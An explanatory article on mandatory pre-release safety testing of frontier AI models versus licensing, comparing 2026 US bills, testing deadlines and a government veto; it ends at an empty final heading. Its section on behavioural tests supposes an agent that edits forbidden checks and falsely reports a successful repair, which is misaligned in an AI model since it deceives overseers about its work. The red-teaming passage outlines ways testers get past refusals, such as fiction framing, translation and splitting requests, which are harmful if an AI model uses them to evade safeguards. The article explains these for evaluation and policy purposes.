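# Mandatory safety testing for frontier AI without licensing: what it can require and when it works

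## Frontier AI, safety tests and the rules now proposed

Mandatory safety testing without licensing is a form of AI regulation that requires developers of the most capable AI models to test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour, or to let outsiders test them. Developers do not need official approval to release their models. This approach lies between two older ones, voluntary testing and licensing. Under voluntary testing, companies choose their own tests and governments can only ask for more. Under licensing, an activity is illegal until an authority permits it, as the sale of new medicines is in most countries.

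The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary testing. Several bills before Congress in late 2026 would make testing mandatory, but they differ on how much power the government should have once the results are available.

### Which models the rules cover

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. Lawmakers need a threshold that companies can apply before anyone knows what the finished model can do, and most have based it on the amount of computing used in training. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, European and industry frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the American version of this threshold to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023.

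The unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The threshold counts all such steps over the whole training run, whatever the speed of the machines. Biden's order put the line at 10^26 operations, and California's SB 53, a transparency law of 2025, uses the same figure. The European Union's AI Act starts lower, at 10^25. A common rule of thumb shows what these numbers mean in practice:

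C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) used to process each token, or piece of text, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the American threshold.

The threshold's main attraction is that a developer can do this calculation before training begins. Its weakness is that computing power is only a rough guide to danger, since better training methods can make a smaller model just as capable. European regulators can therefore designate smaller models directly. American bills often exclude small firms by adding a minimum for revenue or for spending on computing. The bills also differ in whom they bind. SB 53 places duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047, an earlier Californian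 bill that failed, would have extended them to auditors and the companies that supply computing power.

### The severe risks

The American bills concern a short list of extreme harms. According to CSIS, all the state bills cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI system commits with minimal human control. Most also cover loss of control over the AI itself. A harm typically qualifies only if it causes more than 50 or 100 deaths, depending on the bill, or more than $1 billion in damage. European rules cover a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation, rights violations and environmental damage.

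The fear with biological and chemical weapons is that a model could give an untrained person practical help that once only an expert could provide. The cyber risk became much more concrete in April 2026 with Anthropic's model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its developer and users did not intend, and they cannot readily stop or correct it.

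AI that speeds up AI research is a newer concern in legislation. If models do much of a developer's research, the time between model generations could shrink, leaving testers and regulators less time to examine each one. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the draft SAFE AI Act as the first bill to tackle this directly. The bill would let CAISI, the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. They read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The risk also arises when a developer uses a model inside the company, so a rule that takes effect only at public release would come too late.

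### Three kinds of evaluation

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold.

Capability tests measure what a model can do. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so that results from different models can be compared. In October 2026, the company Scale AI published a benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with CAISI. DualChem is meant to help government agencies judge the risks that models pose in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). These risks are hard to judge because much of the same chemical knowledge serves both peaceful and harmful ends.

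A high score on a benchmark does not settle whether a person with the model could do more harm than a person without it. Evaluators call that difference uplift. To measure it, they can split people of similar skill at random into two groups and give both the same task and the same access to the internet, but give the model to only one group. Suppose that 10 of 50 people succeed without the model and 25 of 50 succeed with it. The success rate has risen from 20% to 50%, an uplift of 30 percentage points. Methods are still unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a first public draft of federal guidance on the subject, is open for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

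Behavioural tests examine what a model does with its abilities when it has a choice. A simple version uses an agent, a model that can operate software by itself. The tester asks the agent to repair a faulty program until it passes a set of automatic checks, and forbids it to alter the checks but leaves the file containing them editable. The tester then reads the record of the agent's actions to see whether it repaired the program or changed the checks and reported a successful repair. Because a model can respond differently each time, the tester repeats the exercise many times and counts how often each outcome occurs.

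In the third kind of evaluation, often called red-teaming, testers try to break a model's safeguards. For example, a developer may have trained a model to refuse requests for help with a nerve agent and added a filter that screens its answers. To get around these safeguards, testers might present the request as fiction, translate it into another language, or divide it into pieces that each look harmless. A useful result includes how much skill and time a successful attack took, and whether the same trick works on other forbidden requests.

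The three kinds of evidence depend on one another. If a model plainly lacks a dangerous ability, weak safeguards around that ability matter little. Once it has the ability, the case for releasing it depends on its behaviour and its safeguards, which a capability score does not measure.

### What a safety framework contains

A test result has consequences only if somebody has decided in advance how to respond to it. Developers make that decision in a safety framework, a written policy that sets out which risks the company tests for, which results count as dangerous and what the company will do if it gets them. For example, if a model gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon, the framework might require the company to hold the model back until experts have tried for a set period to break its safeguards and failed.

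State bills often call the same document a safety and security protocol. All nine frameworks that CSIS compared require a company to adopt such a protocol, assess its model's risks, take measures against them, and publish the protocol, with commercial secrets removed if necessary. At a minimum, the protocol must cover how the company will prevent critical incidents and how it will intervene quickly when a risk becomes unacceptable. Nearly all the frameworks also require the company to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies the weights has the model itself and can try to remove its safeguards.

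*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) defines three other instruments that accompany the framework. A model card is a document released with a particular model, describing its capabilities, limitations and safety evaluation results. An incident report informs the authorities of an event such as the theft of a model's weights. An audit is an independent examination of the company's practices.

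Bullock's definition of an audit combines a compliance audit, which checks whether the developer followed its own framework, with an adequacy assessment, which evaluates whether the framework and the safeguards reduce the risk enough, whatever the developer promised. A developer with a weak framework could pass the compliance audit and fail the adequacy assessment.

### Who does the testing

Developers do much of the testing themselves. They have the model, can examine it during training, and decide which outsiders get access to it before release.

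The US government's main AI evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), originally the US AI Safety Institute. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older abbreviation is still used in writing about the bills. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is not a regulator. CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release.

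ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In November the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear political influence over the findings, while others expect closer ties to the White House to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

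The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It also tests frontier models and studies how to evaluate them. There are private evaluators too, the best known of which is METR, a nonprofit that measures, among other things, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete without help. In most places, outside evaluators need the developer's consent to test a model. Illinois is an exception among American states because a 2026 law there requires third-party evaluation.

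### From calls for licensing to the bills of 2026

Proposals for American law have moved from licensing to voluntary promises and disclosure, and since the spring of 2026 partly back again.

- 2023: OpenAI publicly advocated licences for powerful frontier models.
- July 2023: Leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on the safe development of their models, including testing before release.
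- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which contained a disputed duty to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely.
- September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law built around the publication of safety frameworks.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act; with the Illinois law that followed, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier AI legislation.
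- April 2026: Anthropic gave Mythos only a restricted release, and the White House briefly explored government review of the most capable models before release.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which encourages early government access to models and, as the law firm DWT (2026) points out, expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.
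- 12 June 2026: The administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public, a step that Bullock calls de facto licensing.
- August 2026: The White House completed its voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
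- 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on safety practices, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe.
- 19 November 2026: Three members of the House from both parties published the outline of an AI safety bill, which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced.
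- 3 December 2026: The White House published deadlines for the accord, including 31 December for each company to hire an outside auditor, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.
- Early December 2026: A discussion draft of that House bill, now the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act joined Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act.

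Congress had enacted none of the three bills by early December. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Only the MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of such a model.

This shared power to block models makes the first question harder to answer, which is how a duty to test differs from a licence if the government may still stop a particular model. The second question is whether the duty can cover only the tests that companies have already promised or also tests and standards they have not chosen. The third is what makes such a duty effective, so that a bad result changes what a developer does with its model.

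## What separates a licence from a duty to test

A licence and a duty to test differ in the legal default, meaning what a developer may do if it has met every legal requirement and the government hasn't replied. Under a duty to test it may release the model, whereas under a licensing requirement it must keep waiting. The two can feel much the same from inside a company, because in both cases the developer hands its model to outsiders, answers their questions and waits.

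The default determines who bears the consequences when officials are slow or unsure. Under a licence, officials can hold up a model by doing nothing. They need not find a danger or give reasons, and the developer may have to go to court to get an answer. Under a testing mandate, officials who want to stop a model must act in time, use a separate power, and defend their decision. If they are slow, the public carries the risk, because the model is released before anyone outside the company understands it.

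Under a licence, an official judgement has to come before a model's release. A testing mandate can let the government order one model off the market without becoming a licence, because every other model remains lawful without the government's permission. A safety standard can also work without a licence. The law can forbid the release of models that fall below the standard, leave each developer to judge whether its own model meets it, and punish those that judge wrongly.

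A developer cannot always do everything the law requires on its own. It can write a report or hand over a model, but it cannot finish a test that government staff are running. If a law makes release depend on a step that only the authority can complete, and sets no time limit, the authority can block the release by doing nothing, whether or not the law uses the word "licence".

### From registration to approval

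Six kinds of rule cover most of the ground between leaving developers alone and licensing them.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Who decides on release | On what standard | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Give the authority its name and basic details | The developer | Its own | It may release |
| Notice | Tell the authority about a model before releasing it | The developer | Its own | It may release once any notice period ends |
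| Access for a fixed period | Let government testers use the model for a set number of days | The developer | Its own | It may release when the days have passed |
| Compulsory test with a report | Submit the model for testing and, in some designs, publish the results | The developer | Its own, with the results in hand | With a deadline, it may release when the deadline passes; without one, it must wait |
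| Outside certification | Obtain a certificate from a recognised private body | The certifier, if release requires the certificate; otherwise the developer | A standard in the law or in the certifier's methods | It must wait if release requires the certificate; otherwise it may release |
| Approval | Apply to the authority and make the case for release | The authority | A legal standard, such as acceptable risk | It must wait |

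Requirements to register, give notice or provide access leave a developer free to release its model, but a requirement to obtain approval never does. Compulsory tests and certification can restrict release or leave it free, depending on how legislators write them. A private certifier is in practice a licensing authority if developers need its certificate to release a model. If the certificate only brings an advantage, such as protection in lawsuits, developers can lawfully release without it.

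One law can combine several of these rules. It might require every frontier developer to register and the larger ones to submit to tests, without requiring any of them to seek approval. To classify such a law, one must find the strictest condition a developer has to meet before release and ask who can fulfil it.

### A model that needs 60 days of testing

Suppose a model is ready on day 0, the developer hands it to the evaluator that day, and testing takes 60 days. The release date then depends on the rule.

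If an evaluation takes 60 days, a 30-day deadline lets the developer release the model when the evaluation is half done, and a 45-day access rule lets it release when three-quarters is done. If the evaluator leaves the biological tests until last, nobody outside the company will have seen those results by either date. A compulsory test with no deadline delays the release until day 60. Under an approval rule, the authority must also read the results and decide whether to allow the release. If that takes ten days and the authority approves, the model comes out on day 70.

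The rules diverge further when the evaluator's speed changes. Let T be the number of days the evaluator takes, L the limit that the law sets, and A the days an authority needs to reach a decision after the test. The earliest release dates are:

- compulsory test with a deadline: the smaller of T and L
- access for a fixed period: L
- compulsory test with no deadline: T
- approval: T + A, if the authority agrees

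| Rule | Test takes 20 days | Test takes 60 days | Test takes 150 days | Test never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory test, 30-day deadline | Day 20 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Access for 45 days | Day 45 | Day 45 | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| Compulsory test, no deadline | Day 20 | Day 60 | Day 150 | Never |
| Approval, ten days to decide | Day 30 | Day 70 | Day 160 | Never |

In the last column, a compulsory test with no deadline has the same effect as an approval rule. An agency with too few staff could keep a model off the market without anyone deciding to. An agency that disliked a model or its maker could leave the test unfinished and never have to justify a refusal.

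The one remaining difference is that a developer under a pure testing rule may release the model once the test is over, even if the results are bad, whereas an approval authority can refuse. A testing rule with no deadline therefore lets officials delay a release, as a licensing authority can, but not refuse it. Officials who want to keep a model off the market may not need to refuse, because they can extend the delay indefinitely.

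A developer can reduce the wait by submitting a nearly finished version early. If testing starts 60 days before the model is ready, the developer could launch on day 0 under every rule in the table except approval. But the public may then get a different version from the one the evaluator tested, so the law has to specify how large a change requires a new test. If every small update restarts the testing period, even a short deadline becomes a heavy burden for a company that updates its models every few weeks.

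### Deadlines and access periods

The clearest proposal for a compulsory test with a deadline came from a developer, OpenAI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its blueprint for federal law published on 2 June 2026, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the risk that remains despite them. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would make the release decision, publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded to them.

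Under the blueprint, Congress would set a time limit for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Because the developer wouldn't have to wait for CAISI beyond the deadline, the proposal is a testing mandate rather than a licence. The blueprint also calls for thresholds to determine when a new version of a model needs another evaluation.

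Under OpenAI's blueprint, the duty to test would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and OpenAI leaves open who would decide that it had. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not been through a recognised safety evaluation. If an evaluation ran late, the developer could still sell to the public, but the delay could block sales to the government unless another recognised evaluator had already examined the system.

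Khan (2026) argues that "mandatory" here comes close to "advisory". The critique, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, has the same title as the blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. On this reading, CAISI would be a well-funded government red team with a disclosure rule. A developer that ignored a warning would face bad publicity at the time and perhaps liability later. Khan thinks this is workable for most of the framework but not for catastrophic harms, because a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack.

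Khan also objects to the deadline, because an overloaded CAISI would miss it more often and more models would come out untested. An earlier House draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan implied funding of roughly $100 million a year, about ten times CAISI's present budget. Khan doubts that even this would guarantee timely tests, because CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for scarce experts and pay for computing facilities that can handle classified information.

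These two objections need different remedies. More money or a longer deadline would help with unfinished tests, but neither would stop a developer from ignoring the results of a finished one. The government would need the power to block a release, which Anthropic proposed eight days after OpenAI's blueprint appeared. Khan grants that OpenAI's design has a real advantage, since no single government censor stands between a company and its release, but thinks the design gives up the only hard stop in the system to get it.

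Khan suggests a time-limited extension for late tests instead of automatic permission. If the law in the example above allowed one 30-day extension, the model would come out on day 60 with its test complete. The rule would still be a testing mandate, because the developer would know the latest possible release date from the start. But if officials could renew the extension without limit, the test would again have no deadline.

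A Senate bill that stalled in September 2026 took a simpler approach and would have required developers to give the government access to a model 45 days before release. A rule like this guarantees testers a fixed period and gives the developer a launch date that a testing backlog can't delay, but it doesn't guarantee that testing will be finished before launch. If the testers finish early, the developer still has to wait the full 45 days. If they need 60 days, they have to report what they have found so far or continue testing after the launch.

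### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

A bill can also leave the default unclear. In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over material on request, including code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy such a system without meeting both duties, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

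The Senate bill covered in Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) contains no safety criteria that a model must meet before it reaches consumers, although the article describes an approval system with such criteria. The bill's programme would offer tests and give each developer a report on the risks found, but no score would count as a pass. A developer that had taken part and handed over what the department asked for could lawfully release its system even if the report was alarming.

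The bill is closer to a licence in how it could delay a release. It does not define "participate", and it sets no deadline for the department to finish a test. If participating means only enrolling and supplying what officials ask for, a developer could release its model while the tests were still under way. If it means going through the whole test, the developer would have to wait for as long as that took.

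If the developer in the example released its model on day 0 and a judge later adopted the broad reading, 60 days of violation would cost it at least $60 million. A cautious company would therefore probably ask the department for written confirmation and wait for the reply before releasing its model. The bill could lead companies to behave as if they needed a licence, even if its sponsors had not meant to create one. Defining participation and setting a deadline for the tests would remove this problem.

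The programme's stated purpose is to gather evidence for Congress. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The ban on deployment covers only access outside the developer's custody, so a company could keep using an untested model internally without breaking the ban, although it would still have to take part in the programme.

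### Who tests and who can block

The three bills of December 2026 are easy to misread. The one that mentions licences most does not license models, and the one that requires approval has less direct government testing than another of the three.

The FRONTIER Act would let developers release models without a licence, but it would license the private bodies that assess the largest developers. The bill began as H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026 with Trahan among its original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text before the U.S. Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license these bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). The Under Secretary could license an IVO only after finding that it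 is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate, and only licensed IVOs could carry out the required assessments.

Under the same text, the developer decides whether to deploy a model and whether to use it internally. Its safety framework must explain how it reviews the results of its risk assessments to make those decisions. The verifier then judges whether the developer's framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines that level as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. The verifier has to rely heavily on judgement, because nobody has a reliable figure for the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

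The testing mandate is separate from the power to block a release, so an unfavourable assessment would not by itself stop one. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then issue a temporary emergency order. The developer could challenge the order at a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it. If the Secretary does nothing, the model stays on the market.

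Licensing verifiers could still affect developers indirectly. Under the July text, a verifier can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards. It can defend itself by showing that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to carry out. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to report problems, but a developer could release a model over their objections.

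Trahan's revised bill from December no longer has Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three current bills, with no binding federal safety standards, though it keeps the private verifiers and the government's power to block.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December according to a release carried by Targeted News Service, also relies on private verifiers. But it is a licensing bill, because a developer of an advanced model would need approval before releasing it. In the example, the developer would have to wait at least 60 days, and would have to keep waiting if there was still no decision on day 61. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies who would evaluate risks and report them. Congress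 could require such monitors without requiring a licence.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published a discussion draft on 2 December, according to another Targeted News Service release. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Hashim and colleagues write that models would have to meet government safety standards and that the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. They consider this the strongest of the three bills, but they apply the word "licensing" only to the MONITOR Act.

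That classification is right if a developer may deploy when the Secretary has not objected. The sponsors' announcement, from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes the power to stop models as a "targeted emergency authority" for cases of serious and immediate danger, which implies that release is normally lawful. But the draft requires evaluators to test a model before deployment, so the classification depends on what happens when they are late. If the final law made a completed government test a condition of deployment and set no deadline, it would work as a licence, as in the example. It would remain a testing mandate if the developer could deploy after a time limit unless the Secretary had issued an order.

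Under this bill, the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately after enactment, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a model but would have little of the compulsory testing that might help it decide when to do so.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that also included a power to block models, along with a duty of care for AI companies and a provision overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. It also leaves the first decision with the company, which has to answer for that decision afterwards.

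### Was there a licence in the summer of 2026?

These classifications depend on what the law allows, but companies also respond to what they expect officials to do. A power that officials seldom use can lead companies to wait for permission that no law requires. Critics of the Trump administration argue that this happened in June and July 2026.

In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan described President Trump's executive order of 2 June as a voluntary scheme with a 30-day review period. A developer could refuse to take part without breaking any rule. Under the order's disclaimer, nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

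Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but offered it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked it to limit the launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government on a general release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

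*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 article from the Center for American Progress, argues that these events together created a licensing regime, though it accepts that no single one did. According to the article, OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and understood that a "voluntary" request carried a threat. The article also argues that the government could now decide which models came out, when, and who got them first, without publishing its standards.

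The government used different means in the two cases. Anthropic faced a legal restriction on particular models already in use, rather than a wait for approval that no law required. Export controls are a form of licensing, since they forbid certain transfers to foreigners unless the Commerce Department permits them. Foreign access to those models had been legal by default, but under the controls it required permission, and in practice everyone lost access. The restriction relied on existing law and did not oblige any other developer to seek permission.

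GPT-5.6 fits the definition of de facto licensing much better. OpenAI was ready to launch and no published rule prevented it, but officials asked it to hold back, and it made the model generally available only after they agreed. Given what Altman said, it is hard to argue that OpenAI would have chosen the limited launch anyway. The restriction was short, with 12 days between the preview and the reported green light, but the speed of approval doesn't affect whether it counts as licensing.

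Whether OpenAI acted out of fear is harder to establish. The Center for American Progress infers that it did from the sequence of events and the administration's long dispute with Anthropic over military contracts. That is plausible, since the export controls were only two weeks old. But OpenAI might also have agreed to a short delay because it shared the government's concern about cyberattacks, or because it wanted to stay on good terms with an important customer. The public statements do not show which of these motives it had.

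The administration has a reasonable case on the law. Its order created no duty to submit models, and OpenAI could legally have refused the request it received. The disclaimer is also narrower than its critics suggest, because it limits only what that section of the order authorises and does not rule out the use of other powers, such as export controls, against a particular model. The order and the action against Anthropic are therefore legally compatible, although the Center for American Progress calls them a stark contradiction. Mythos's capabilities in cyberattacks also gave the government a security reason to act, and the think tank concedes that the move may have been legitimate and that another administration might have made it.

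These arguments show that the administration did not create a licensing system in law. They do not refute the claim that one exists in practice, because de facto licensing by definition operates without a legal requirement. The evidence supports that claim for the launch of GPT-5.6, but it is weaker for a general system because it consists of one delayed launch and one set of export controls. Hashim and colleagues nevertheless treat the practice as established by December, and describe the MONITOR Act as in effect formalising the administration's current approach. If a developer released a frontier model without waiting for the government's answer, or against its wishes, and suffered no retaliation, that would be evidence against a general system.

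If the critics are right, the informal system lacks protections that a statute could provide. A licensing law can set a public standard, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal, whereas the administration did not publish its voluntary framework. The Center for American Progress warns that officials could use this secrecy to favour a political ally or a company the president's family had invested in, though it presents these as hypothetical risks. It proposes keeping a government power to restrict models, but Congress would make that power temporary, require officials to disclose its use, and let developers challenge it in court.

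## Arguments for and against giving government a veto

A government veto over frontier models can be either an approval rule, which covers every release, or a targeted power to stop particular models. Opponents usually have an approval rule in mind, but most 2026 proposals are closer to a targeted power, so some standard objections are weaker against them than they first appear.

### Designs for a veto

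The most detailed academic design, *Certified Safe* (2024), borrows from how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need official authorisation before starting a training run above a computing threshold. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for deployment, and the developer would plan an experiment to demonstrate each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A model that met every requirement would receive a document stating how the developer could lawfully deploy it.

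*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) was more cautious. It said that licences were justified only for the riskiest AI activities, where other regulation seemed inadequate, and that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described a gradual route called "release gate regulation". Companies would first share their own test results, then independent bodies would run the tests, and eventually regulators might decide whether to authorise deployment.

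The most prominent proposal for a veto now comes from a developer. Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would publish a review of each company's risk report. A government agency could then act if it found one of four violations:

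- The company had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could seek fines or forbid the company to deploy further covered models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use. Anthropic offers all this as a set of options rather than a finished design, and adds several optional limits on the agency. The agency might have to sue instead of imposing penalties itself, and it might be barred from acting on its own view of the risk. In an emergency, it could act before a court ruled, but the measure would lapse unless a court upheld it in time.

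Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares this system to the FAA in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside the framework. He argues that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fall short of high safety standards. The comparison makes the framework sound stricter than it is. An aircraft maker must wait for its certificate, but a developer under Anthropic's framework could release a model unless the agency intervened. The framework calls for regular outside evaluations and a risk report every six months, but it doesn't clearly require an evaluator to finish before each release. The agency would therefore often be acting against a model already in use, or against the company's next one.

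### Is there a standard to apply?

Officials can approve models consistently only if they know what counts as a pass. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubt that anyone can set such a standard for a general-purpose model. A crash test is useful because it imitates real car accidents. Nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when its developer finishes it, so regulators have no equivalent situation to imitate. Developers also update models often, and an update can change the risks after a model has passed.

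Khan finds the same gap with the specific dangers that lawmakers want to test for. There are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, how much AI contributes to its own improvement, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. Without agreed methods, one official might refuse a model that another would approve, and the developer would not know what to fix.

Supporters of a veto answer that regulators can ask a few narrow questions, such as whether a model gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen, instead of certifying it as safe for every purpose. *Certified Safe* also proposes that the regulator write separate requirements for each model. But it lists writing a complete set of requirements, and designing reliable experiments to go with them, among the five main challenges for its own scheme, a concern close to the sceptics' own.

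If nobody knows which test result is too dangerous, a company's decision to release its model is also a matter of judgement. The lack of a standard therefore does little to show that the company should make the final decision. It is a better argument for limiting the grounds on which officials may block a model. A demonstration that a model can carry out a serious attack is a much firmer reason to block it than a benchmark score whose meaning experts dispute.

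### The cost of waiting

Holding back a useful model also harms people, although they are harder to identify. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that defenders of critical infrastructure need the most capable models quickly to stay ahead of attackers.

Review periods also tend to grow. *Certified Safe* reports that a 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, and a review now takes six to ten months. This delay may be tolerable for a drug that will sell for decades, but it could take up most of a frontier model's useful life, because a successor can arrive within months.

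Supporters reply that a short delay can be worth its cost if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion of benefits in its first year but has a 0.5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected harm of $5 billion. Waiting 60 days for a test costs about $1.6 billion in lost benefits (10 × 60/365). If the test detects 80% of dangerous models, and someone then keeps those models off the market, it prevents $4 billion of expected harm, more than the delay costs. If the chance of disaster is only 0.1%, the test prevents just $0.8 billion of expected harm, about half the cost of the delay. The benefit and cost are equal when the chance of disaster is about 0.2%.

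These figures are invented, and they ignore false alarms, which would make waiting less attractive. They do show that the 60-day delay is not an argument against a veto specifically, because a mandatory test before release causes the same delay. A veto adds to it only if officials order more tests or need more time to decide. The benefit of adding a veto to mandatory testing depends on how often developers would otherwise release a model that had failed.

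### Would a veto protect the largest companies?

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (AI as Normal Technology, 2023) argues that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. This concentration could itself be dangerous, because if thousands of applications run on the same model, attackers can exploit one flaw in all of them. The licensed companies would also gain more influence over policy, and could dismiss their critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) predicts that licensing would be an "insurmountable" barrier for many new companies.

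The barrier is already very high, however. Belfield estimated that a frontier training run in 2030 could use as much electricity as the largest nuclear power plants produce and require a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. No start-up or university could afford that, with or without a licence. Anthropic's thresholds would also exempt any company below both the revenue and spending limits, even if its models are large.

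This reply doesn't remove the problem for a company just below the thresholds, which might avoid growing past them. It also doesn't stop large companies from shaping the tests. Anderljung and colleagues, who favoured licences for the highest risks, accepted that regulation can strengthen established companies and suggested subsidies for smaller ones. When Anthropic published its proposals, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse it of trying to lock in its dominance. Those critics may be right about the motive, but a rule that benefits the company that proposed it can still reduce the risk to everyone else.

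Much of the burden would come from testing, whether or not officials had a veto, because a company would still have to hire evaluators, protect its model weights and write reports. A veto adds the risk that a model will never go on sale. A large company can absorb that loss, but a company with only one model may not survive it, and investors know this in advance. Clear criteria and quick decisions would therefore help newcomers more than a lower fee or a shorter form.

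### Could officials abuse the power?

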